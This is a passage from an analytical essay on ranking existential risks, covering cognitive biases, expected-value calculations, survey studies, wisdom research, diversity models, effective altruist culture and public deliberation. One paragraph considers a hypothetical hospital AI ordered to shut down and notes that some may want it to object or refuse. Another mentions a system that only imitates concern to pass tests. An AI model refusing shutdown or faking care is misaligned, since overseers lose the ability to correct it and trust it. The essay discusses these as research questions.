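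Calculating expected value is a good way to correct scope neglect, because a risk to eight billion people counts for 8,000 times as much as an equally likely risk to one million. But the calculation can't correct a bad probability estimate, and biases can push these estimates in either direction. Availability bias makes unprecedented disasters seem too unlikely. The conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed story more probable than a simpler claim it contains, can make them seem too likely. For example, a story in which an AI system tricks a laboratory into building a virus may feel more believable than the claim that AI causes a catastrophe, although it can't be more probable. Knowing about all these biases therefore doesn't tell us whether Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI is too high or too low.

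### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between the first two. Parfit thought the difference between the last two was bigger, because survivors could rebuild but extinction would end humanity's whole future.

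In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction by asking participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the population, and one that kills 100 per cent. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, a large majority in most groups, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or between 80 and 100 per cent. Other participants saw versions in which the victims were zebras, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, the text reminded participants of the long-term consequences, or survival led to a utopia. The table shows the share who saw the greater difference between 80 and 100 per cent.

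| Version of the question | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterility versions support the first part, since both make immediate deaths less prominent. However, the effect of the sterility version was not statistically significant in the US sample. The reminder supports the second part, though it may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

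The majority is right if only deaths count, because the step from 0 to 80 per cent is four times as large as the step from 80 to 100. Their answer is an error only for people who care about future generations and forgot about them. Half of the British participants who saw the reminder still didn't change sides, which looks more like a difference in values or expectations than an oversight. In a separate American survey by Schubert and colleagues, people who expected a better future also thought extinction was worse.

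The answers from people focused on existential risk are also hard to interpret. The researchers recruited these participants through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, and kept only those who named existential risk as their most important cause. Their views may have come from careful reflection, or may be what drew them to the cause in the first place. Only 28 of them answered the plain version.

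The superforecasters gave nuclear war the higher probability of killing a tenth of humanity and AI the higher probability of causing extinction, so this value judgement decides which risk ranks first. If a catastrophe with survivors counts as 1 unit of harm and extinction as *k* units, nuclear war scores (4 − 0.074) + 0.074*k* and AI scores (2.13 − 0.38) + 0.38*k*, where the subtractions avoid counting extinctions twice. AI therefore ranks first once *k* is above about 7. Someone who counts only deaths would set *k* at 10 if the typical catastrophe with survivors killed a tenth of humanity, but at 5 if it killed a fifth. Someone who counts every future generation would make *k* enormous. Psychologists can help people notice which *k* they have been using, but experiments can't show which *k* is right.

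### What happens when people learn to calculate

If the public simply doesn't know about expected value, teaching people about it should lead them to give extinction a higher priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, as part of a set of studies conducted between 2022 and 2024.

Americans ranked extinction below most everyday problems despite recognising the danger. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent, close to the experts' estimate in the forecasting tournament, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 per cent. These numbers may be fragile, given how far the public's estimates fell when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds. Asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's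 very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked it against seven ordinary problems, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Americans said the risk would have to reach about 30 per cent to deserve the highest priority.

In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of their 1,000 participants how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. This lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent, which is still very high by the standard of expected value. Even someone who demanded certainty before putting the city first should accept a threshold 8,000 times lower for eight billion people, or 0.0125 per cent. But these participants gave extinction no higher priority when comparing it directly with healthcare, education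 and other current problems.

The lesson in expected value lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and 85 per cent of those who took it answered at least two of three practice problems correctly. But the trained group gave extinction the same priority as the untrained group, and their median estimate of its likelihood was lower, at 5 per cent against 12. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, may already have been reasoning roughly this way, or may hold priorities that are hard to shift.

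Fifteen minutes is a weak test of a method that effective altruists practise for years. Still, the result fits the complaint that people's worldviews determine their priorities before they calculate anything. It provides little evidence about how the public would rank individual risks, because Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction as a whole and named AI, engineered pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war only as examples.

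### Knowledge that calculation may leave out

The case for cultivated judgement begins with research on wisdom. Igor Grossmann and other researchers met in Toronto in July 2019 to settle disputes about what the word means, and published a "common wisdom model" in *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (2020). *Wisdom in the digital age* explains that the model has two parts, moral aspiration and "perspectival meta-cognition". The second covers almost everything in integral altruists' definition of wisdom. The moral part matters too, because a good fraudster is also skilled at seeing things from other people's point of view.

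Agreement among researchers doesn't make the model correct. *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life*, a commentary on the model, criticises Grossmann and his colleagues for barely discussing earlier models, including one very similar to theirs. The *Wisdom* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that wisdom is hard to distinguish from related qualities and doesn't reliably increase with age. A foundation that wanted wise people to choose its grants would therefore struggle to identify them.

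John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist who helped to write the 2020 paper, makes a broader claim about what calculation omits. *The Four Ways of Knowing* lists the kinds of knowledge in his theory as propositional, procedural, perspectival and participatory. They are easiest to tell apart in a concrete case, such as a safety inspector at a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses:

- Propositional knowledge is knowing that something is true. The inspector knows that the laboratory stores a certain virus.
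- Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as test an air filter.
- Perspectival knowledge comes from being in a situation and seeing what stands out. She notices that the staff prop open a safety door when they are in a hurry.
- Participatory knowledge comes from fitting into a place and its culture. She used to work there, so former colleagues tell her about an accident that nobody reported.

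Only the first kind can be entered directly into a spreadsheet, but the inspector can turn much of the rest into numbers, for example by estimating that this laboratory is three times as likely as the average one to have a leak. An analyst who leaves out her knowledge may simply not have asked her for it.

Vervaeke and his co-authors also make a stronger claim, which a better interview wouldn't address. According to *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a living thing must work out what is relevant before it can apply any rule of inference, and no algorithm can fully capture this process. Expected value can rank options only after someone has chosen which ones to consider. Someone comparing AI safety with pandemic prevention, for example, has already left out other options, such as diplomacy.

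This is a good argument that people need judgement to frame the problem, but it doesn't show that their judgement is good. Yudkowsky's catalogue describes failures of the same ability whose successes Vervaeke's theory describes. The availability heuristic, for example, is a sense of what is relevant, and it misleads people on the flood plain because the floods they remember seem to be the only ones that matter.

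Jonah Wilberg (JonahW) applies these ideas to effective altruism. He would keep formal models for "small worlds", where people can list the possibilities. For the larger world, where they can't, he would add "ecologies of practice" such as meditation, art and relational exercises. A reader who had studied extreme uncertainty in wildlife conservation objected that all uncertainty can be quantified. Before tossing a coin, the reader could assign probabilities to heads, tails, the edge, a bird flying off with it and "something I have never even conceived". The reader was willing to let intuition make the decisions if someone showed evidence that it gave better results.

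Jonah Wilberg replied that people don't need to know that they will get a better result. He said that intuition depends on this being impossible to prove to the analytical side of the mind, and that intuition also brings a sense of meaning that can outweigh the discomfort of not knowing.

The reader's point about the coin is less damaging than it looks. Anyone can write down a probability for the unimagined, but the example gives no basis for choosing between 1 per cent and 20, or for deciding what to do about it. Wilberg's reply doesn't help a donor either. If one experienced meditator feels drawn to AI safety and another to nuclear disarmament, neither the strength of the feeling nor the comfort it brings is a reason to back one cause over the other.

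### When a simple rule beats an optimal one

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer offers a testable defence of informal judgement. He calls a rule of thumb ecologically rational if it suits the environment where people use it, even if it ignores most of the available information. In *Rationality and Relevance Realization*, Riedl and Vervaeke contrast this view with the search for optimal models and argue that each approach can borrow from the other.

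The standard example comes from investment. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins says Gigerenzer is fond of a story about Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for working out how to spread money across shares. Markowitz's method finds the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given amount of risk, but it requires the investor to estimate each share's average return, how much that return varies and how it moves with the others. The 1/N rule of thumb is to divide the money equally among the N investments and estimate nothing.

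DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the two on seven sets of market data, using returns from outside the period used for the estimates. None of the 14 optimising models they tried was consistently better than 1/N on trading volume, return relative to volatility, or the guaranteed return that an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio. Errors in the estimates outweighed the gains from optimisation. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that with 25 investments, the basic optimising method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to outperform 1/N. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the study and found that 1/N was still hard to beat. Other researchers have had more success with methods that don't use estimates of average returns, which are the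 least reliable input.

Nobody has 250 years of data on extinctions, but whether donors should therefore divide their money equally among the risks depends on how different the risks are. Suppose a foundation has $100m for AI safety and pandemic prevention, nobody else funds either, and each doubling of the money spent on a problem does the same amount of good. If a doubling does three times as much good in AI safety as in pandemic prevention, the best division is $75m for AI safety and $25m for pandemic prevention. If it does ten times as much, the best division is about $91m and $9m. The foundation doesn't know the true ratio, and its estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The table shows how large a perfectly divided budget would need to be to do as much good as the foundation's $100m does on average.

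| How the foundation divides the money | AI three times as valuable | AI ten times as valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | $88m | $68m |
| By an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 2 | $96m | $98m |
| By an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 10 | $63m | $77m |

Equal division beats estimation only when the errors are large and the options are fairly similar, as investments in the same market often are. Effective altruists think that problems can differ by factors of thousands. If they are right, even a very poor estimate will usually be better than none. The investment study is therefore a strong reason to avoid fine distinctions between risks of similar importance, but only a weak objection to putting a much larger risk first.

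The result of equal division also depends on how people list the options. If the options are AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, AI gets a quarter of the money. If people split AI into five smaller problems, as MacAskill's proposal might suggest, it gets five-eighths. If they add asteroids and volcanoes, each gets as much as nuclear war. People who use the rule don't have to estimate probabilities, but they still have to decide what is relevant.

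### Where intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman became known for studying errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for studying professionals whose intuition works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they looked for where they disagreed and found that they largely agreed. They conclude that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. The person's confidence is not a reliable guide. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* reports a clear consensus among researchers that intuitive expertise emerges only under particular conditions.

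Chess meets both conditions, because the rules stay the same and a player who makes a bad move soon loses a piece. Rowson, a grandmaster, can therefore trust his sense of a good move. But chess is a misleading model for the metacrisis, because nobody has faced the metacrisis before and a civilisation that fails won't get a second attempt.

Extinction gives forecasters no feedback. Smaller disasters and near misses provide a little, more for pandemics than for advanced AI. The lack of feedback weakens a wise person's hunch that AI is the greatest danger and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent equally, since neither could draw on past extinctions. The explicit estimate's only advantage is that other people can check it more easily.

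Defenders of intuition can fairly reply that much of the work on existential risk consists of judging people, motives and organisations, and that people get feedback on these judgements without an extinction having to occur. Someone who has hired fifty researchers has seen which ones finished their projects, and a diplomat finds out which promises governments kept.

Such judgement can make a large difference. A project that removes 0.002 percentage points of risk if it goes well and adds 0.003 if it goes badly breaks even, as before, at a 60 per cent chance of success. If an experienced grant-maker knows the team and has good reason to put its chance at 80 per cent, the expected benefit becomes 0.8 × 0.002 − 0.2 × 0.003, or 0.001 percentage points. If she puts it at 40 per cent, the project's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit. Much of the dispute about AI safety concerns whether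 the work backfires, so a good judge of character may contribute more than a more precise estimate of AI risk.

The feedback is still worse than in chess. A grant-maker rarely learns what the people she rejected would have achieved, and a dishonest founder may do well for years before anyone finds out. Many experienced investors trusted Bankman-Fried. Her skill also mainly helps her choose between projects. It would change the ranking of the risks only if she had learned something about a whole field, for instance that organisations founded to make AI safer tend to speed up its development.

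### Do training and inner work help?

Integral altruists expect meditation and similar practices to improve people's decisions, and they plausibly could. For example, someone with a career in AI safety has personal reasons to rank AI risk first, and might correct for those reasons after learning to notice them. *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition* recommends reflecting on one's own thoughts, goals and emotions to help make decisions under radical uncertainty. However, it is a call for research and concedes that the approach is "not a cure-all".

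The "distanced self-reflection diary" is a more specific method for perspective-taking, in which people write about their experiences in the third person, as if they had happened to someone else. The University of Waterloo's *Igor Grossmann* page lists a 2021 article on using it to train wisdom. The method is meant for conflicts in people's own lives. Learning to handle a quarrel with a colleague more wisely might help someone divide money between AI and pandemics, but the two tasks are very different, so the benefit may not transfer.

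Forecasting is closer to the task. *The Wise Mind Balances the Abstract and the Concrete* cites research in which context-sensitive "foxes" predicted geopolitical events better than "hedgehogs", who rely on abstract principles alone. Short courses in probability have also made people somewhat more accurate in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting questions of this kind resolve within months or a few years, so they meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions much better than extinction does. But as the existential risk tournament showed, accuracy on short-run questions may be little help in deciding whose long-run estimates to trust.

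None of this research shows a practice changing how people rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war. The lesson in expected value and the reminder about the long term come closest to testing this directly. The lesson did not change people's priorities, while the reminder changed the number of people who thought extinction was uniquely bad.

Inner work could do good without changing the ranking. One of Jonah Wilberg's readers argued that people keep giving for longer when a cause means something to them. Twenty years of work on the second most important risk will achieve more than ten years on the most important one followed by burnout, unless work on the most important risk is at least twice as valuable per year.

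A proper trial would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign grant-makers to several months of meditation, perspective-taking, forecasting training or none of these, then give everyone the same budget and the same evidence on each risk. A difference in how the groups divided the money would show that the training had an effect. To find out whether the effect was an improvement, the researchers would also need predictions they could check within a few years, such as which projects will meet their goals and which AI companies will keep their safety promises.

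## Does the culture of the people who rank risks distort the ranking?

Better training for grant-makers will achieve less if they all come from similar backgrounds and tend to make the same mistakes. Several critics think existential risk research has this problem. They say a small group with similar educations, values and funders decided what counts as an existential risk, and that a different group would have ranked the risks differently.

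### How a definition can change the answer

Cremer and Kemp made this case in *Democratising Risk* (2021) while working at two of the field's main research centres, in Oxford and Cambridge. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field, combining transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists value the prospect of enhanced beings with longer and richer lives than ours. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, so they think adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermists think the effects on the far future matter most, at least in some decisions.

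Few people seem to hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes total utilitarianism. Yet these beliefs shaped the field's original definition of existential risk, written by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that his definition covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress.

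Suppose, with invented figures, that a permanent ban on advanced AI would lower the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points but raise the chance that technology stalls forever by 3. Two people who agree on these probabilities could still disagree about the ban. One who wants to prevent extinction should support it, while one who uses Bostrom's definition and treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad should oppose it, because the total risk rises by a point.

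Ord's definition refers to humanity's "long-term potential" instead. He suggests that people first make the world safe and then work out together what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can tell which risks threaten our potential until someone has said what it is. This is a good objection when the threat is a permanent dictatorship or a collapse without recovery. It matters much less for extinction, which Cremer and Kemp accept almost everyone wants to avoid. When participants in the forecasting tournament estimated the risk of extinction alone, AI still came first, so a techno-utopian definition can't explain its ranking there.

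Cremer and Kemp also noticed that people in the field were often willing to stop dangerous biological research but not AI research. Ord, for example, thought AI was the largest risk but recommended work on aligning it rather than a halt. Cremer and Kemp suggest that this may be because AI, unlike making viruses more dangerous, is central to the techno-utopian future. If the worldview did discourage proposals to stop AI research, that effect had weakened by March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, one of the field's own organisations, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

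### Who effective altruists are

The movement's 2024 survey had 2,078 respondents. About 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were White, and the median age was 31. Seventy per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5 per cent on the right. Of those who named a university, almost 30 per cent had attended one of the world's top 25. Respondents have become slightly more varied over time; 76 per cent were men in 2014, and 83 per cent were White in 2018. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement. *EA Survey 2024* also cautions against comparing their racial make-up directly with that of the countries they live in, because effective altruists differ from the general population in income and education too.

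If these backgrounds shaped the ranking, people from different backgrounds should rank causes differently. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 70 per cent of the survey's respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, much the same as for global health. The figure was 62 per cent for biosecurity and just over a third for climate change. Women and non-binary respondents rated climate change and mental health higher than men did, but these differences were small compared with the effect of involvement in the movement. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9 per cent of the movement's resources to longtermist causes, compared with 29.7 per cent for less engaged ones.

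Gender therefore seems to matter less than some critics suppose, but the movement's culture may still matter a great deal, since engagement partly measures exposure to it. People who spend more time in the movement may have learned good arguments for working on AI, or may have picked up their friends' opinions. Those who disagreed may also have left. The survey's researchers could follow the same people for several years to see whether their ratings changed after they became more involved, and what the people who left had thought. They have already linked some respondents' answers from 2022 and 2024 to track changes in political views.

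### Shared habits of thought

A second group of critics focuses more on how effective altruists think than on who they are. The 2022 forum essay *Effective Altruism Risks Perpetuating a (Severely) Harmful Worldview* lists several habits of thought, including a reliance on analytic reasoning, a belief that good things should be maximised, and "social atomism", or treating individuals as the basic units of society. Its author thinks these habits make people overlook how crises interact, and that they reinforce a Western outlook that may be a cause of those crises.

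Social atomism could affect a ranking. An analyst who adds up harm person by person might count the deaths in a war but miss the loss of the institutions that kept other risks under control. The same analyst can include this loss after noticing it, as the earlier example of great-power tension shows, so the habit makes the omission likely but not inevitable.

In the essay's broader argument, the author uses the same method they criticise. They say that even a small chance that the effective altruist worldview permanently closes off other forms of human flourishing, such as those described in Buddhism, deserves great weight because the loss would be so large. But someone could say the same about a Buddhist worldview, since the loss would also be enormous if non-attachment made people less determined to prevent a catastrophe. The author anticipates this objection and replies that spreading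 Buddhist principles has little downside, since it might make voters less hawkish and so slow arms races, but offers this only as a "toy example". A small chance of a huge harm is not a reason to change worldviews when the alternative also carries a small chance of a huge harm.

About ten effective altruists, writing anonymously in early 2023, were more worried about the movement's institutions. They said that effective altruists use "value-aligned" to describe someone who accepts a package of views, including utilitarianism, the techno-utopian approach and the formula based on scale, neglectedness and tractability. A few funders pay for most of the work, so anyone who doubts the package has a reason to keep quiet. As an example, the writers cited an entrant in a 2022 contest for criticism of the movement who used a pseudonym for fear of harming their career. The entry warned about taking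 money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. It won nothing, and his company FTX collapsed a few months later.

The anonymous writers also quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who doubted that people who had missed the danger to their own fund could predict the end of humanity. But professional investors from outside the movement missed the fraud too, so the failure doesn't show that a shared worldview was to blame. The contest is better evidence, because someone did raise the problem and the movement had a process that was supposed to reward doing so.

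Another forum member made a similar complaint about AI safety, arguing that the people who enter the field already find advanced AI frightening. They become senior, choose the research topics and award the grants, and newcomers adopt their views. People in the field, the member argued, treat rising scores on tests of AI capability as evidence of danger, but seldom ask how well the scores predict harm outside the laboratory. The author admitted that the post relied on "vibes" from several years of conversations. One commenter had found people in the wider AI safety community to be open about their uncertainty and also worried about war, pandemics, inequality and the climate. The author agreed, and limited the criticism to AI safety within effective altruism.

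A simple check would be to ask people in the field, before the next round of tests, which results would make them less worried. If they can't name any, their belief isn't based on the scores.

### From a shared background to a shared error

None of these criticisms shows that the ranking is wrong. Someone who believes that the Earth goes round the Sun only because a teacher said so is still right. Cremer and Kemp accept this, writing that representativeness "itself says nothing" about whether the field's philosophy is correct. They argue that relying on a single unusual outlook is risky when nobody knows which outlook is correct.

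Statistics gives a more exact version of their worry. Suppose that *n* people estimate the same risk, that their errors are typically the same size, and that the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the errors of 100 people are uncorrelated, their estimates are equivalent to 100 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 9, and with a correlation of 0.5, to about 2. At a correlation of 0.5, adding another thousand similar people would hardly help. But one newcomer whose errors were independent of everyone else's would supply about half as much information as the whole original group, provided that the others gave the newcomer's estimate enough weight.

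The formula is a reason to be less confident in any consensus among similar people. It doesn't show which way they are wrong, so it can't justify moving AI down the list. For that, a critic would need evidence that the shared error inflates estimates of AI risk more than estimates of other risks.

The forecasting tournament provides a little evidence. Its experts had much closer ties to effective altruism than its superforecasters and gave far higher estimates of the risk from AI, but both groups ranked AI first. If the movement's culture inflates the estimates, it seems to affect their size more than the ranking of risks. The two groups might also share a bias from another source, such as an interest in forecasting.

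### When diverse groups do better

Critics often go further and argue that a more varied group would find better answers. They usually rely on a 2004 model by Lu Hong and Scott Page. As *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* explains, the model places possible solutions around a circle and gives each a random value. Each searcher can check only the solutions at certain distances ahead, and moves to one if it has a higher value. When one searcher gets stuck, the next continues from there.

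The following invented example shows part of such a circle. All the places not shown have values below 60.

| Place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 60 |

Ann can look one or two places ahead. Starting from place 0, she moves to 1 and then to 3, where she gets stuck with a value of 30. Bob can look exactly four places ahead. He stays at place 0, which has a value of 10, because place 4 has a value of only 5. Ann is the better searcher, but a second person with her method would also get stuck at place 3. If Bob takes over from her there, he finds a value of 60 at place 7.

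Hong and Page showed that a diverse team of average searchers can outperform a team of the best individuals. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* describes two effects that explain this result. Diverse groups explore more of the possibilities, and the best individuals tend to resemble each other because they succeed by using similar methods. Both effects depend on conditions, including a search landscape with many peaks where people can get stuck and a large number of available methods.

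*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that the formal proof gets its result from assumptions that have little to do with either diversity or ability. One is that the pool contains many copies of each searcher, so a large random team will almost certainly include every type, while a team of "the best" fills up with copies of one searcher. The theorem also assumes that some type can always improve on any solution except the best one, so a team with every type always reaches the best solution. Using assumptions meant to make the comparison fairer, the paper derives an opposite theorem, that ability beats diversity. This criticism weakens the claim that mathematics has proved diversity superior, but it doesn't affect the example of Ann and Bob, which only shows what can happen.

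The type of diversity also matters. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* points out that the model is about how people represent and search for solutions, and warns that confusing different kinds of diversity leads to unjustified inferences. A man and a woman who took the same economics course may search in the same way, while two men, one trained in economics and the other in anthropology, may not. The model therefore supports hiring people with different methods more directly than it supports balancing a team by race or gender, though there may be other reasons to do that.

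A bigger obstacle to applying the model to existential risk is that nobody can check whether a new ranking of AI and pandemics is better than the old one, and people with different values may disagree about what "better" means. Ann and Bob, by contrast, both see at once that 60 is better than 30. The model fits the search for projects more closely, because a team can often recognise a good idea that none of its members would have thought of alone.

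*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports earlier findings that diversity matters more than ability when groups estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. If so, a diverse group would be better suited to estimating the risk from AI, and a group of specialists would be better suited to proving that an alignment method works.

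### Instrumental and relational worldviews

A 2026 forum essay claims that people with different worldviews search for risks in different places. It contrasts an instrumental worldview, in which people treat the world as something to use for human ends, with a relational one, in which they see themselves as in a relationship with the world and care about it for its own sake. Either could lead someone to protect a forest, but the author expects the instrumental person to act only when the damage threatens people, and the relational person to be careful from the start. That is too simple, since a farmer who needs an aquifer has a purely selfish reason to check its level long before it runs dry.

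The essay's author associates the instrumental worldview with controlling AI. Alignment then means making sure a system obeys its constraints, and the research includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), monitoring, and mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification. In the relational worldview, alignment means producing a system that cares about people. Researchers would try to train stable, kind dispositions that carry over to new situations, so that the system would not even consider harming people. The author cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has suggested that advanced AI may need something like a "maternal instinct" towards humans.

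Much of this is a difference in description. A person with a thoroughly instrumental outlook may still want an AI system that cares about people, because it might be safer than one that merely follows rules. MacAskill put the character of AI systems on his list of causes because of its scale and neglectedness. Carlsmith, whom the essay also cites for his contrast between trusting and controlling attitudes, works on the document that sets out the intended character of Anthropic's Claude models. The argument also conflates what a developer cares about with what the AI system cares about, but a developer may care deeply about the natural world and still train a system that doesn't care about anyone.

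The two views disagree when care and obedience conflict. Suppose a hospital's AI system receives an order to shut down and predicts that patients will die if it complies. Someone who puts control first wants it to shut down anyway, because people may be unable to tell a sound prediction from a mistaken or deceptive one, whereas someone who puts care first may want it to object or even refuse. The two kinds of researcher would reward different behaviour in training, so here the worldview does change the research.

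A developer who tried to train an AI system to care about people would still need the tools of control, because a system that had only learned to imitate concern might pass every conversation test. Interpretability research could help to reveal the difference. The best reason to fund relational work is therefore that it may add methods that people who think only about control would miss. This work would affect the ranking of risks only indirectly. If care turned out to be easy to train and verify, AI risk would become more tractable, so an extra dollar would reduce it more.

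### Asking the public

Cremer and Kemp want deliberative democratic processes to help decide which risks are worth taking. The 2026 essay cites an experiment by Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project as evidence that wider participation can improve AI.

In 2023, researchers asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, how an AI system should behave. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's, and produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. That is roughly 38 votes each, so most people voted on only a small fraction of the statements. The researchers turned statements with wide support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They compared a model trained on it with one trained on a constitution written by Anthropic's own staff. The two models were about equally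 capable, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias.

Companies have since used public input in a limited way. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added a principle on disability rights from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave, and changed some of its published guidelines where respondents disagreed with them.

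The experiment shows that ordinary people can write principles that work in training without obviously reducing the model's abilities. It is weaker evidence for the essay's claim that alignment research needs other "ways of knowing", such as the participatory kind in Vervaeke's theory, because the participants contributed sentences and votes, which are highly propositional. The organisers also had to choose which statements to keep and how to word them, so their worldview still had some influence.

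The experiment can't show whether the public would rank extinction risks well. A principle such as "be fair to disabled people" expresses a value, and researchers can soon test how a model trained on it behaves. But a claim that AI is three times as likely as a pandemic to cause extinction is about facts, and a majority vote doesn't make it more likely to be true. The Collective Intelligence Project has also published a report on public participation in prioritising AI risks, which *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) cites. That report is closer to this debate, but comparing AI risks with one another doesn't require people to decide how AI compares with nuclear war.

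Public input also has biases. In surveys about extinction, for example, people neglect scale and answer differently depending on the wording. A sample of a thousand Americans represents a country with less than a twentieth of the world's population, and no survey includes future generations.

A citizens' assembly would be more useful for settling a question of value that the ranking depends on, such as how many times worse extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors. The assembly could hear the arguments and choose that number, and forecasters could supply the probabilities. This would fit Cremer and Kemp's own proposal to separate the study of risks from the ethics of extinction.

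### Can the movement correct itself?

Defenders reply that effective altruists have ways to find their mistakes. They publish their reasoning on the movement's own forum, where anyone can criticise it and where all the forum posts cited in this section appeared. They also fund forecasting tournaments and have offered prizes for criticism. The movement's priorities have changed too. Global health clearly led the 2015 survey, but by 2024 AI had drawn level with it and animal welfare had joined the top group.

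A change in priorities shows that the culture is not fixed, but the change could come from good arguments or from new recruits. The tournament is a more direct test of open argument, and its participants hardly changed their views after four months. In the survey, respondents who gave AI a high priority were more likely to reject the idea that effective altruists should defer to mainstream experts. They may be right, since experts can be slow to recognise a new danger, but refusing to defer makes correction from outside less likely.

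Another defence, from a forum commenter, is that longtermists are heavily over-represented in existential risk research but other views are over-represented in most other fields, so each community can specialise and everyone benefits. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found something similar in a computer model. When people differed in what they knew, grouping those with similar knowledge worked best in the long run, because each group preserved its own knowledge and the network as a whole stayed diverse. Mixing people worked better when they differed in ability.

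Specialisation works only if other communities also study the problem and the groups learn from one another. By December 2021, according to Cremer and Kemp, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196m for work on potential risks from AI, and the main research centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. If one community supplies most of the money and most of the experts whom governments consult, its members' errors can spread through the whole field. Specialisation is a more convincing defence for global health, where effective altruists are a small group among many, than for existential risk.

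## Can systemic and cultural change be achieved, and in time?

A more varied group of experts might conclude that additional funding should go to changing institutions or culture rather than to reducing any single risk. But the funding would not help if nobody knew how to change institutions and culture deliberately, or if the change came too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### What counts as systemic change?

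The most recent attempt to settle the matter within effective altruism is *Has systemic change been neglected by EA?*, a series of four forum posts from August and September 2026. A small group of volunteers spent about three years on it, including several months agreeing on a definition. In the second post, *Systemic change*, they define the term as the "transformation of an entire system", rather than small improvements in its parts. People bring it about by dealing with the root cause of a problem.

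The volunteers want organisations to pay attention to root causes, side effects and feedback, and who gains or loses power. A malaria charity might decide that one root cause of the disease is an unfair distribution of the resources people need to buy medicine. It would also ask whether its own programme weakens local institutions, and whether the people it helps have any say in what it does.

They define a root cause strictly, as something whose removal ends the problem indefinitely. A commenter named Tobias looked for historical examples that met this definition. The biggest problem he could think of that people had solved at the root was smallpox, which they ended with a vaccine, although delivering it took a lot of organisation. For malaria, he also suggested a technical solution, a gene drive that would spread through wild mosquitoes. The best systemic example he could find was the Montreal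 Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but it works only while countries keep to it.

One of the volunteers suggested votes for women instead. She had trouble naming a measurable problem that the vote had removed, since women's position improved without becoming equal, and she conceded that "addressing a root cause" may be ill-defined. This concession matters because permanence is one of the main attractions of systemic change. If a treaty or a right also needs upkeep, it differs from a bed net in how long it lasts and what it costs to maintain, and an analyst can estimate both. The volunteers also acknowledge that durability can be a drawback, because a bad systemic change is hard to undo.

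A looser definition avoids this difficulty. If systemic change means changing the institutions, incentives or norms that produce many problems at once, women's suffrage clearly qualifies, whether or not it removed a root cause.

### How systemic is effective altruism already?

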